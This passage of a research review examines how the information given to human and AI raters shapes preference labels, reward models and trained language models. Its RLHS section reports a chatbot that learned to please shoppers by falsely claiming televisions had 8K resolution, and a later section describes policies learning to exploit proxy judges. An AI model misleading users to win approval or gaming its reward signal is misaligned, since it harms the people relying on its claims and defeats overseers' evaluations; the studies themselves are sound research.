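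The researchers then tried replacing the earlier messages with something shorter. The table gives agreement between raters as kappa.

| Earlier context shown | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request only | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary written by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's one-line statement of what the user wants | 0.51 | 0.53 |

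Raters who saw no earlier messages judged more responses to be relevant and useful. Siro and colleagues suggest that these raters gave responses the benefit of the doubt because they had no evidence against them. For example, if a user asked for a comedy five messages ago and now writes "anything else?", almost any film will seem to fit to a rater who can't see the earlier request.

Final relevance labels matched 61% of the time between raters who saw no earlier messages and raters who saw seven. Final usefulness labels matched only 15% of the time. Random labels on a three-point scale would match about a third of the time, so most of the usefulness labels probably moved in the same direction. Yet raters who saw no earlier messages agreed with one another more than raters who saw them.

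Raters agreed less about usefulness when they saw the full context, partly because it contained conflicting evidence. In some conversations, the recommender suggested a film that had already come up, and the user then said they would watch it. Raters who knew about the repetition had to decide whether the response was still useful.

The summary only partly replaced the conversation. It raised agreement on relevance from 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.70 for seven messages, and some raters complained that it lost the user's emotion. The user's first request did better than either, and a simple search for phrases such as "looking for" could find it. The first request worked because these users rarely changed what they wanted, but in the warfarin conversation it might be about something else.

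Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the people who had asked for the films, so they could measure whether raters agreed with each other but not whether the raters were right. Their raters also scored single responses rather than comparing pairs. In a preference pair, leniency towards both responses would cancel out, but a rater who can't see the request still can't tell which of two films fits it.

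### The same question from different users

Sometimes the information raters lack was never in the conversation. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied requests that leave out who is asking and why. They sampled 3,580 requests from five datasets used to test language models, and three AI models all classified 1,881 of them as needing more context. The researchers supplied that context as generated follow-up questions with answers, about nine pairs per request.

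One of their examples is "Is coffee good for you?", with the follow-up "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes." Response A might list antioxidants and mental alertness as benefits and say to enjoy coffee, while response B might say that caffeine can raise blood pressure and suggest limiting it and asking a doctor. A healthy adult who wanted a quick answer would probably prefer A, because B is mostly about a problem they don't have. B is clearly better for the user with hypertension. A rater who sees only the question has to imagine one of these users, and two careful raters can imagine different ones.

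The researchers compared three pairs of models from 2024. For each pair, three crowdworkers judged each of 100 requests, and a panel of AI judges judged the full set. The table shows the percentage of requests each model won, with the first-named model first. The remaining requests were ties.

| Models | Judges | No context | Context for judges only | Context for models and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
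| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | AI | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | AI | 47.4–47.1 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | AI | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

Giving context to the judges alone leaves the responses unchanged. It reversed the AI judges' winner for all three pairs of models but never the people's. The people's winner changed for two pairs, and only when the models had also received the context and written new responses. For human raters, then, the reversed rankings may reflect how well each model used the context rather than a change of mind about the same text. (Individual labels could still have changed, as they did beneath MultiPref's stable rankings.)

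Malaviya and colleagues report that agreement rose by 3 to 10 percentage points. Among people judging unchanged responses, agreement with the majority label rose from 66–71% to 71–75%. Three people choosing at random among A, B and a tie would average 63% on this measure, so agreement was low throughout. None of the human judges' increases was statistically significant on its own. The AI judges' increases were mostly larger, and all were significant.

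The instructions changed along with the information. People with context had to check each response against every follow-up answer before choosing. The AI judges were instructed to prefer the response that met more of the user's requirements. Some of the extra agreement may therefore come from having a checklist. The checklist may also partly explain why the judges cited surface qualities such as style and length 5 to 7 points less often in their stated reasons when they had context.

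The researchers also looked at which users default answers suit. GPT-4o answered requests without context, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of user. The answers seemed to suit young to middle-aged adults with a basic knowledge of the subject, a Western cultural background and a middle or high income. People then rated some of these answers, covering 25 requests per trait. Their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, so the finding about income is the weakest. The study did not trace these defaults to raters, though raters who have to imagine a user might well imagine someone like themselves.

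### Telling raters who is speaking

Giving raters more information can change what they count as a fault. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers whether each tweet offended them personally and whether it could offend anyone. The sample of 1,351 tweets included many in the African American English dialect, and five people in each condition judged each tweet.

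One group saw only the tweet. A second also saw the dialect that a program had inferred from the tweet's words, and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. A third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

| Information given | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
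| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All these differences from the first group were significant except the effect of dialect on "offensive to you".

Some raters may have learned something factual, for example that a phrase they found rude is ordinary among speakers of the dialect. But information about race also changed raters' answers about their own reactions, which required no prediction about other readers, so at least some raters seem to have applied a different standard to the same words. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that raters may also have wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced. About three-quarters of the raters described themselves as white, and the experiment had no independent way to determine which tweets were offensive.

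The researchers also trained classifiers on two existing datasets. One classifier wrongly marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English associated with white users. They did not train a classifier on the labels from their own experiment, so it is unknown how much of that gap the extra information would have closed.

### Judging after the outcome

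A rater who judges advice usually has to predict how it will turn out, and confident advice can make the prediction too rosy. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried collecting feedback after a simulated outcome instead. In their main task, a chatbot helps a shopper choose among three products:

1. The chatbot has the full details of every product, but the shopper has to ask for them.
2. The shopper buys one product or none.
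3. A language model simulates the result, for instance that the television lacks the 8K resolution the shopper needed.
4. A rater compares two such interactions, knowing how each turned out.

The simulation is meant to depend on the products and the shopper's decision, not on what the chatbot says about the products. A false claim can still persuade the shopper to buy a television, but it doesn't change the television's quality.

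The researchers used one language model, Llama 3.1 70B, as the shopper, the simulator and the rater, so no human supplied the training labels. It produced 10,000 training comparisons for each task. A purchase scored −1 if it failed the shopper's requirement, and otherwise up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. Buying nothing scored 0. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained against a reward model, with satisfaction measured from −1 to 1.

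| Feedback | Shopper's satisfaction | True value to the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on feedback given before the outcome learned to please shoppers and mislead them. In one example, it claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The chatbot trained on later feedback correctly said that none had it. Simulations from the smaller model were less accurate, but the resulting chatbot still helped shoppers somewhat on average.

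Two hundred people, divided between the two versions of the finished chatbot, tested them in ten shopping scenarios. Right after the conversation, they rated the version trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the other 3.69. After they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, measured by whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second.

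This is good evidence that people can miss a serious fault in a policy when asked to judge it too early. It is weaker evidence about training on human hindsight, because the labels came from a language model.

Liang and colleagues also calculated how much a rater could still miss after seeing N steps of an outcome. If each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, and R is the largest possible difference in reward at a single step, the error in comparing two outcomes is at most

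γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, the error can be as large as about 3.1R after ten steps, and is less than 0.05R after fifty. A shopper who bought the wrong television finds out on opening the box, but harm from medical advice can take much longer to appear. The simulator also needs the relevant facts. If it is given only the fact that someone with a headache took ibuprofen, it will probably predict that the headache went away.

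### Sources, searches and verdicts

Raters can also get help checking a response without waiting to see its consequences, but they may trust that help too much.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several versions of an AI assistant for raters verifying facts. The analysis covered claims on which the AI was relatively unsure, with a confidence of 0.62 or less. Some versions showed the AI's overall judgment, while another showed only search results and the evidence the assistant picked out.

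Showing raters only evidence and search results worked best. When the AI's judgment was correct, raters who saw this material were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 61.5% at baseline. When the AI was wrong, they did no worse than baseline. Other versions helped more when the AI was right but did more harm when it was wrong, so they did not raise accuracy overall. This would be expected if raters mostly copied the AI, since a rater who always copies an AI that is right 60% of the time will be right equally often.

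The result gives only limited reassurance about misleading evidence, because the researchers classed a case as wrong based on the AI's judgment. The search results and evidence shown to raters in those cases could have been sound. The researchers note that this makes their measure of over-reliance less accurate.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) tested written explanations in fact-checking. Earlier studies had found that a fluent summary of why a claim was true or false could persuade people of the wrong answer. In this experiment, the explanations quoted relevant parts of the evidence and said how each supported the AI's verdict or its uncertainty. People who read them followed incorrect advice no more often than people who received no explanation. The researchers suggest that seeing the evidence may have made bad arguments easier to spot, but warn that selective quotation could be highly persuasive.

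For the ibuprofen question, these findings favour showing raters a drug reference's entry on warfarin over a note that an AI considers response A safe. They don't show that a layperson would interpret the entry correctly. Both studies concerned factual claims, not preferences between responses. *Show me the evidence* recommends further tests with domain experts, who may use explanations differently from crowdworkers.

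### When the reward model gets less than the raters

Better-informed raters can produce labels that a reward model has no way to explain. Suppose a developer shows raters whether the person asking about coffee has hypertension, but trains the reward model on only the question and the responses. With invented figures, raters choose A 80% of the time when the user is healthy and 5% of the time when the user has hypertension. A third of the users have it, so the overall share of labels for A is

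(2/3) × 0.80 + (1/3) × 0.05 = 0.55

The reward model therefore learns a gap of 0.20 in A's favour for every user. It ranks A first even for a user with hypertension, although nearly all the raters who judged for that user chose B. Pairs that give the model the same input carry opposite labels, so it can only average over them.

If the reward model also receives the answer about hypertension, it can learn a gap of 1.39 in favour of A for healthy users and 2.94 in favour of B for the others. The same problem arises when raters look something up, such as a drug interaction, and the reward model gets only the response. It then has to recognise the danger from what it learned earlier or rely on cues such as a cautious tone. The shopping chatbot, by contrast, had access to the product details, so DPO could connect a false claim with the product it misdescribed.

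Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, propose making context an explicit input to the reward model. They split its error into two parts. Let Δ be the true score gap between two responses, Δ_z the gap in context z, and p(z) the probability of that context given the request. A hat marks the model's estimate. Then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) · |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| · |p(z) − p̂(z)|

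The first sum is the error in judging responses once the context is known, and the second is the error in guessing the context. In the coffee example, averaging the two true gaps gives −0.06, which slightly favours B. Pooling the labels favoured A, for the same reason that the college chatbot left out the Pell Grant. If the reward model's values for both gaps are exact but it assigns only a 10% probability to a user having hypertension, its average becomes 0.95, which favours A. The error of 1.01 comes entirely from that wrong probability.

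This approach works only if reward models use the context they receive. To test that, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of contexts that reverse which of two responses is preferred. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better response covers vitamins and history if the essay is for a nutrition class, and sales if it is for a business competition. The researchers gave the context either as a short criterion or as a description of the user's situation.

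| Model | Correct without context | With a criterion | With a situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reward model, before further training | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| The same model after training with contexts | 51% | 98.5% | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% |

Every pair appears with both labels, so no model can exceed 50% accuracy without seeing the context. The trained model's scores are high, but the researchers designed the examples to be easy to judge once the context is known. When people checked 100 samples of each kind, they agreed with 97% of the labels for one kind and 95% for the other.

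The gains were much smaller on real people's choices. For conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 inferred a likely context from the prompt and the two responses. Adding that context raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 was also shown which response the person had chosen, but a context inferred from that choice can reveal the choice to the trained model.

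Reward models also ignored context that conflicted with how they usually scored responses. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction that ratings should be random, so a model that followed it would match the original preferences half the time. On Chatbot Arena, the 7B model matched 67% of them before the further training and 53.5% after it. When the instruction was to reward bad responses, the model still matched the original preferences 52% of the time after the further training.

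A developer may be able to infer some context from a user's earlier choices. The researchers invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses as each user would. The trained reward model predicted 53% of the choices with no profile, 76% with a profile inferred from 32 examples, and 80% with the true profile. Inferring a profile could work for lasting preferences, such as for technical detail, but 32 choices between essays are unlikely to reveal that a user takes warfarin.

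Pitis and colleagues tested reward models but did not train policies against them. A policy would need the context too. If its input doesn't include the user's blood pressure, it has to treat everyone who asks about coffee alike, and its best response may be a question about it.

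## Models trained on feedback from different raters

Many of the earlier experiments examined only the labels or the reward model. A few research teams have trained language models on feedback from chosen sets of people. The fullest such comparison divides raters by gender, politics and ethnicity, not by expertise.

### Seven models and six groups of raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five AI responses to prompts about gender, many of which were hostile, and rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped and helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses. All raters were shown responses from the same set and read the same definitions, so the groups did not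 differ in their guidelines or in what they could see.

Men's odds of calling a response toxic were 18% lower than women's, though the paper describes this as men finding the responses 18% less toxic. If 30% of women called a response toxic, about 26% of men would. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to call a response emotionally aware, and Black participants were more likely than white participants to do so. If the paper's figures for these differences also refer to odds, 50% of liberals would correspond to 56% of conservatives, and 50% of white participants to 59% of Black participants.

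Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. The two groups in each comparison contributed equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' responses for toxicity on a continuous scale and for emotional awareness as yes or no. The table shows both scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Groups compared | Effect of training on the first group's ratings | Approximate 95% interval |
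|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity 3.5 points lower | 1.3 to 5.7 |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness 4.9 points higher | 1.2 to 8.6 |
| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness 4.6 points higher | 1.9 to 7.3 |

(The intervals follow from the reported p-values of 0.002, 0.010 and 0.001.)

Changing only the raters therefore changed how the finished models behaved. It is less certain that the cause was gender, politics or ethnicity. The intervals account for differences between the seven models, but all seven learned from the same people. The study's 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and anything peculiar to those ratings would show up in every model. Raters within a group also disagreed considerably about toxicity, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experiments lacked a useful control,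 which would have been to split the whole pool of raters at random, train models on each half and measure how much they differed.

To produce this result, the groups must have ranked some responses differently, or given tied ratings to different pairs, leaving DPO with different pairs to learn from. A difference in average strictness would not explain the result by itself, because the paper describes the preferred response in a training pair as the one with the better rating. If men had rated every response as slightly less toxic, the same responses would have been preferred.

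The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness. Two human experts checked 50 responses, and their agreement with the automatic scores averaged 85%. That is high enough to show that the scores are informative, but it doesn't rule out a bias of a few points towards one group's standard. If Black raters rewarded a kind of emotional attention that GPT-4o-mini tends to miss, the models trained on their ratings would score lower even if they had learned exactly what those raters wanted.

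All the prompts concerned gender, and one uncensored model wrote all the rated responses. The seven models trained on the feedback had already had their safety training removed or weakened, so a developer starting from an ordinary assistant would have less toxicity to remove. Because DPO needs no separate reward model, the study shows that different raters led to different behaviour, but not how their scores for particular responses differed.

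### The question, the scale and the vote

Ali and colleagues also used the same ratings to vary how they turned people's answers into training data. They report that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote, and that five-point ratings reduced it 22% more than yes-or-no ones. These percentages compare one reduction with another, so they can't be set directly against the 3 to 5 points between rater groups. When both are measured in points, they are closer in size.

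| Choice | Reduction in toxicity | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point or two-point ratings | 24.2 or 19.8 points | 4.4 |
| Every rating or the majority vote | 24.2 or 15.8 points | 8.4 |
| Training on answers about toxicity or about emotional awareness | 24.3 or 14.6 points | 9.7 |
| DPO or GRPO, trained on both questions | 15.9 or 2.0 points | 13.9 |

The scale therefore mattered about as much as the choice of group. The question raters answered mattered about twice as much. The same people had judged the same responses, but models trained on their answers about toxicity became considerably less toxic than models trained on their answers about emotional awareness. This is unusually direct evidence that what raters are asked affects the final model. However, the choice of question made no statistically significant difference to emotional awareness. Training on the toxicity answers raised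 it by 6.8 points, and training on the emotional awareness answers raised it by 8.3.

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. It changed the models so little that a study that used only GRPO might have missed any difference between groups of raters.

Ali and colleagues conclude from the voting result that disagreement carries a useful signal. Based on their other figures, a simpler explanation may be that the methods that did well used every rater's answer. Averaging the ratings for each response, which erases disagreement, reduced toxicity by 22.9 points, nearly as much as keeping them all. Picking one rater's answer reduced it by 14.6 points, about the same as the majority vote. With roughly three raters per response and five possible answers, there was often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random, so the "majority vote"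 must often have been one person's answer.

Keeping only the responses on which all raters agreed reduced toxicity by just 3.9 points. This method discarded the roughly 85% of responses on which raters disagreed, so the small reduction may be due more to the loss of examples than to the loss of minority views.

Other evidence on strength of preference comes from NVIDIA, the chip maker, which also publishes preference datasets. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained reward models on one set of comparisons with several versions of the Bradley–Terry loss. The ordinary version ignores how much better the rater thought the chosen response was. Another multiplies the loss for each pair by that strength, m, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

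loss = −m · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 91.5% to 92.7%. A third version, which was trained to produce a wider score gap for stronger preferences, did no better than the ordinary one. Finer ratings can therefore help, but whether they do depends on the training method.

### Specialists with instructions about style

Unlike Ali and colleagues, NVIDIA selected raters for their knowledge of a subject when it built its next dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The dataset contains 40,476 comparisons in four parts. Raters of science and mathematics questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed work experience in software engineering, and raters of material in other languages had to be fluent. The fourth, general part had less strict requirements. Three to five people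 judged each comparison, and they could search the web but not use AI tools.

A reward model trained on the three English-language parts of the dataset ordered 73.7% of pairs correctly on JudgeBench, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones. The best reward model reported until then had reached 64.3%. The improvement can't be credited to the raters' expertise, because the dataset also had new prompts, responses and guidelines, and no group of non-specialists labelled the science or code comparisons.

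The specialists' high agreement is not evidence of their skill either, because it was measured after the researchers filtered out disagreement. For each comparison, they kept the three most similar judgments and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. After filtering, agreement was 0.894 on the science part and 0.896 on the general part, on a scale like kappa's. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the same kind of filter raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.843, and removing near-ties raised it to 0.878. If only one of five programmers spots a serious bug, this filter will usually discard that programmer's judgment and keep three of the others.

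Guidelines can redirect raters' expertise. For the code part, NVIDIA asked its programmers to consider whether code was correct, had enough comments and followed an established style. Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on three of the parts and tested them on JudgeBench and RM-Bench, another set of pairs with a known better answer.

| Training labels | Code, RM-Bench | Coding, JudgeBench | All subjects, RM-Bench's hard pairs |
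|---|---|---|---|
| General | 63.1% | 59.5% | 67.5% |
| Science and mathematics | 68.5% | 66.7% | 70.1% |
| Code | 65.5% | 54.8% | 52.2% |

In the hard pairs, the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted. The reward model trained on programmers' labels did barely better than chance on these, but it scored 94.0% on the easy pairs, where the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted. It was also worse at judging code than the model trained on science and mathematics labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that the instructions about comments and style are responsible, since both tests reward only correct code. That seems plausible, and a software company may even want a reward model that takes comments and style into account. But Wang and colleagues did not have programmers label the same code for correctness alone, so differences in the prompts could also have contributed.

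Wang and colleagues also trained policies from one 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.3, and tested them on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The starting model scored 62.4.

| Reward model | Accuracy on RM-Bench | Policy's score on Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Three English-language parts | 79.9% | 87.0 |
| Other languages | 82.4% | 69.8 |
| NVIDIA's previous reward model | 70.7% | 80.7 |

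The most accurate reward model produced the weakest of the three policies. Razin and colleagues had shown in theory that this could happen when a reward model's scores are too close together, but that is only one possible explanation here. Another is that the policies were trained on different prompts. Each used the prompts from its reward model's data, so the second policy was presumably trained in other languages before being tested mainly in English. Whatever the cause, a developer who chose raters by their reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench would have picked the dataset that led to the weakest policy.

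### A reward model for each researcher

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward model for each of five raters instead of comparing groups. Two raters were PhD researchers, and three were AI models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). All five rated the same 2,000 AI-written research ideas, five for each of 400 requests. The team held back 80 requests and used them to test how often each reward model ranked two ideas in the same order as a given rater.

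| Whose ratings trained the reward model | Predicting PhD researcher 1 | Predicting PhD researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

The reward model trained on each person's feedback predicted that person's judgments best, but the model trained on the other person's feedback was only 1.9 points worse for one and 5.3 points worse for the other. Ouyang and colleagues had found a similar gap, with a reward model predicting raters it had learned from about 3 points better than raters it had not. Two people with similar training seem largely interchangeable as sources of feedback for a reward model.

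People and AI models were not interchangeable as raters. A reward model trained on Haiku's ratings predicted the second researcher's ratings slightly worse than guessing would. A developer who replaced this researcher with Haiku to save money would be training the reward model on preferences nearly unrelated to the researcher's. Differences in setup may explain some of the gap. The reward models trained on AI ratings also received a literature review as input, while the others did not. The AI raters also added up seven scores for qualities such as novelty and feasibility, while the people gave one overall rating.

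Gu and colleagues next trained an 8-billion-parameter policy for each rater. To stop it from earning reward with impressive wording, another AI model rewrote every idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it. A third AI model, the quality judge, then took off points:

reward = predicted taste − penalties for unfaithfulness, lack of novelty, infeasibility, insignificance, incoherence, bad format and excess length

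The first researcher preferred their own policy's idea to one from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the second did so in 17 of 30. Neither result is convincing, because chance alone would produce 19 or more about one time in ten. Even a clear win over GPT-4.1 would not show that a policy had learned one person's taste, because the policy might just write better ideas. The right test is to show each rater ideas from their own policy and from someone else's. Gu and colleagues did this only with the AI raters. Each AI rater chose its own policy's ideas more often than any other rater's, which it chose in 3% to 37% of comparisons.

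Most of the benefit may have come from an AI judge's general quality checks rather than from learning individual taste. When the researchers removed the judge, Terra preferred the full system's ideas to the reduced system's in 69 of 76 comparisons. When they removed the reward model trained on Terra's 2,000 ratings, Terra preferred the full system's ideas in 51. Both parts helped, but the judge helped more, at least for this rater.

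The study doesn't compare experts with non-experts. Both raters were researchers, and the requests ranged from mathematics to public policy, so each must have judged many ideas outside their own field. A comparable test of expertise would train one reward model on experts' labels and another on crowdworkers' labels for the same responses, then train a policy against each. MultiPref already contains both kinds of label, so researchers could use it in this way to test Jha's conjecture that reward models inherit the disagreement between experts and crowdworkers.

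### Experts who write the criteria

Rating thousands of responses is a poor use of a pharmacist's time. An expert can instead write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and leave the scoring to an AI model:

1. The expert writes the criteria for a question or a type of question and gives each a number of points.
2. An AI judge reads every response the policy writes and decides which criteria it meets.
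3. The total becomes the reward.

For the user on warfarin, a pharmacist might give five points for warning that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding and two for suggesting an alternative, and take off five for recommending a dose with no warning. The judge then only has to recognise whether the warning is there, which requires no knowledge of warfarin.

But the judge has no guidance on anything the pharmacist did not foresee. A response that gives the warning and then says paracetamol is safe in any amount earns all seven points unless the judge notices the error and is allowed to lower the score. Experts may also struggle to put their standards into words, as Lin and colleagues' results suggested.

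### Correcting the reward during training

A rubric written in advance also can't anticipate how a policy will change as it learns to score well. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a way for an expert to keep correcting the AI judge. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Train the policy against scores from a cheap AI judge, the proxy.
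2. Stop when the expert's opinion of the policy's work begins to fall, or after a fixed number of training steps.
3. Have the expert write detailed comments on a fresh sample of responses.
4. Use the comments to improve the proxy, then continue training.

The fresh sample matters because a proxy that scored the early responses accurately may still give high scores to poor later ones. Anthropic trained its 2022 assistant in a similar cycle, collecting new labels from crowdworkers about once a week.

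A stronger AI model served as the expert in these experiments. Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged plans for AI safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. In each case, the proxy and the policy started as the same model. Ye and Benton first trained policies directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 judgments. This raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured how much of that gain each method that used fewer expert judgments could recover.

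| Method | Share of the gain, stories | Share of the gain, plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy without correction | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics, rewritten as training went on | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Retraining the proxy on 3,000 judgments, then 1,500 per round | about 80% | 100% |
| Retraining on more: 20,000 then 10,000 for stories, 6,000 then 3,000 for plans | 100% | 100% |

The expert model wrote the rubrics, which were grading instructions for the proxy, after reading ten responses along with its own assessments and the proxy's. The researchers generated 10 or 20 rubrics at a time and combined the three whose grades agreed best with the expert's. For stories, they used about 3,000 expert judgments, mostly to choose between rubrics and to check whether the policy had started to get worse. Nearly all the benefit came from the first round of rubrics. For plans, the rubrics did no better than the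 proxy's original instructions.

Retraining worked much better, apparently because of the comments. A proxy trained on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the version for stories that used the most, lasted fewer than 200 training steps in each round before the policy learned to exploit it. With the same number of judgments, a proxy trained on the comments without the scores did as well as one trained on both.

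Written reasons don't always help. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, reward models trained to write out raters' justifications before choosing a response scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for those trained to give only the choice. Those justifications came from people, and the test measured accuracy on fixed pairs. Ye and Benton used long assessments by an AI model and tested how well the proxy held up when a policy was optimized to raise its score. The results could differ because the reasons were different, or because reasons help a proxy withstand optimization without improving its accuracy on fixed pairs. No experiment here separates these two explanations.

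Choosing proxies that agreed more with the expert usually led to better policies. In some later rounds, however, the policy got worse according to the expert, even though the proxy's scores still rose and fell with the expert's. Measuring this agreement properly took about a thousand expert judgments.

Even after this reduction, the number of judgments is large for human experts. If a person needed ten minutes to read and comment on a story, the first 3,000 judgments would take 500 hours and each further round would take 250. The study covered two tasks, with one or two training runs per method. It also defined success as the expert's approval, so a policy that learned to exploit one of the expert's blind spots would have counted as a success.

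The expert model, Opus 4.1, was also fairly consistent, and its scores typically varied by four or five points out of 100 when it graded the same story repeatedly. Human experts may vary more, and a project that needs thousands of judgments would probably have to hire several. Those experts would sometimes disagree, as MultiPref's often did, so someone would have to decide whose comments the proxy should learn from.
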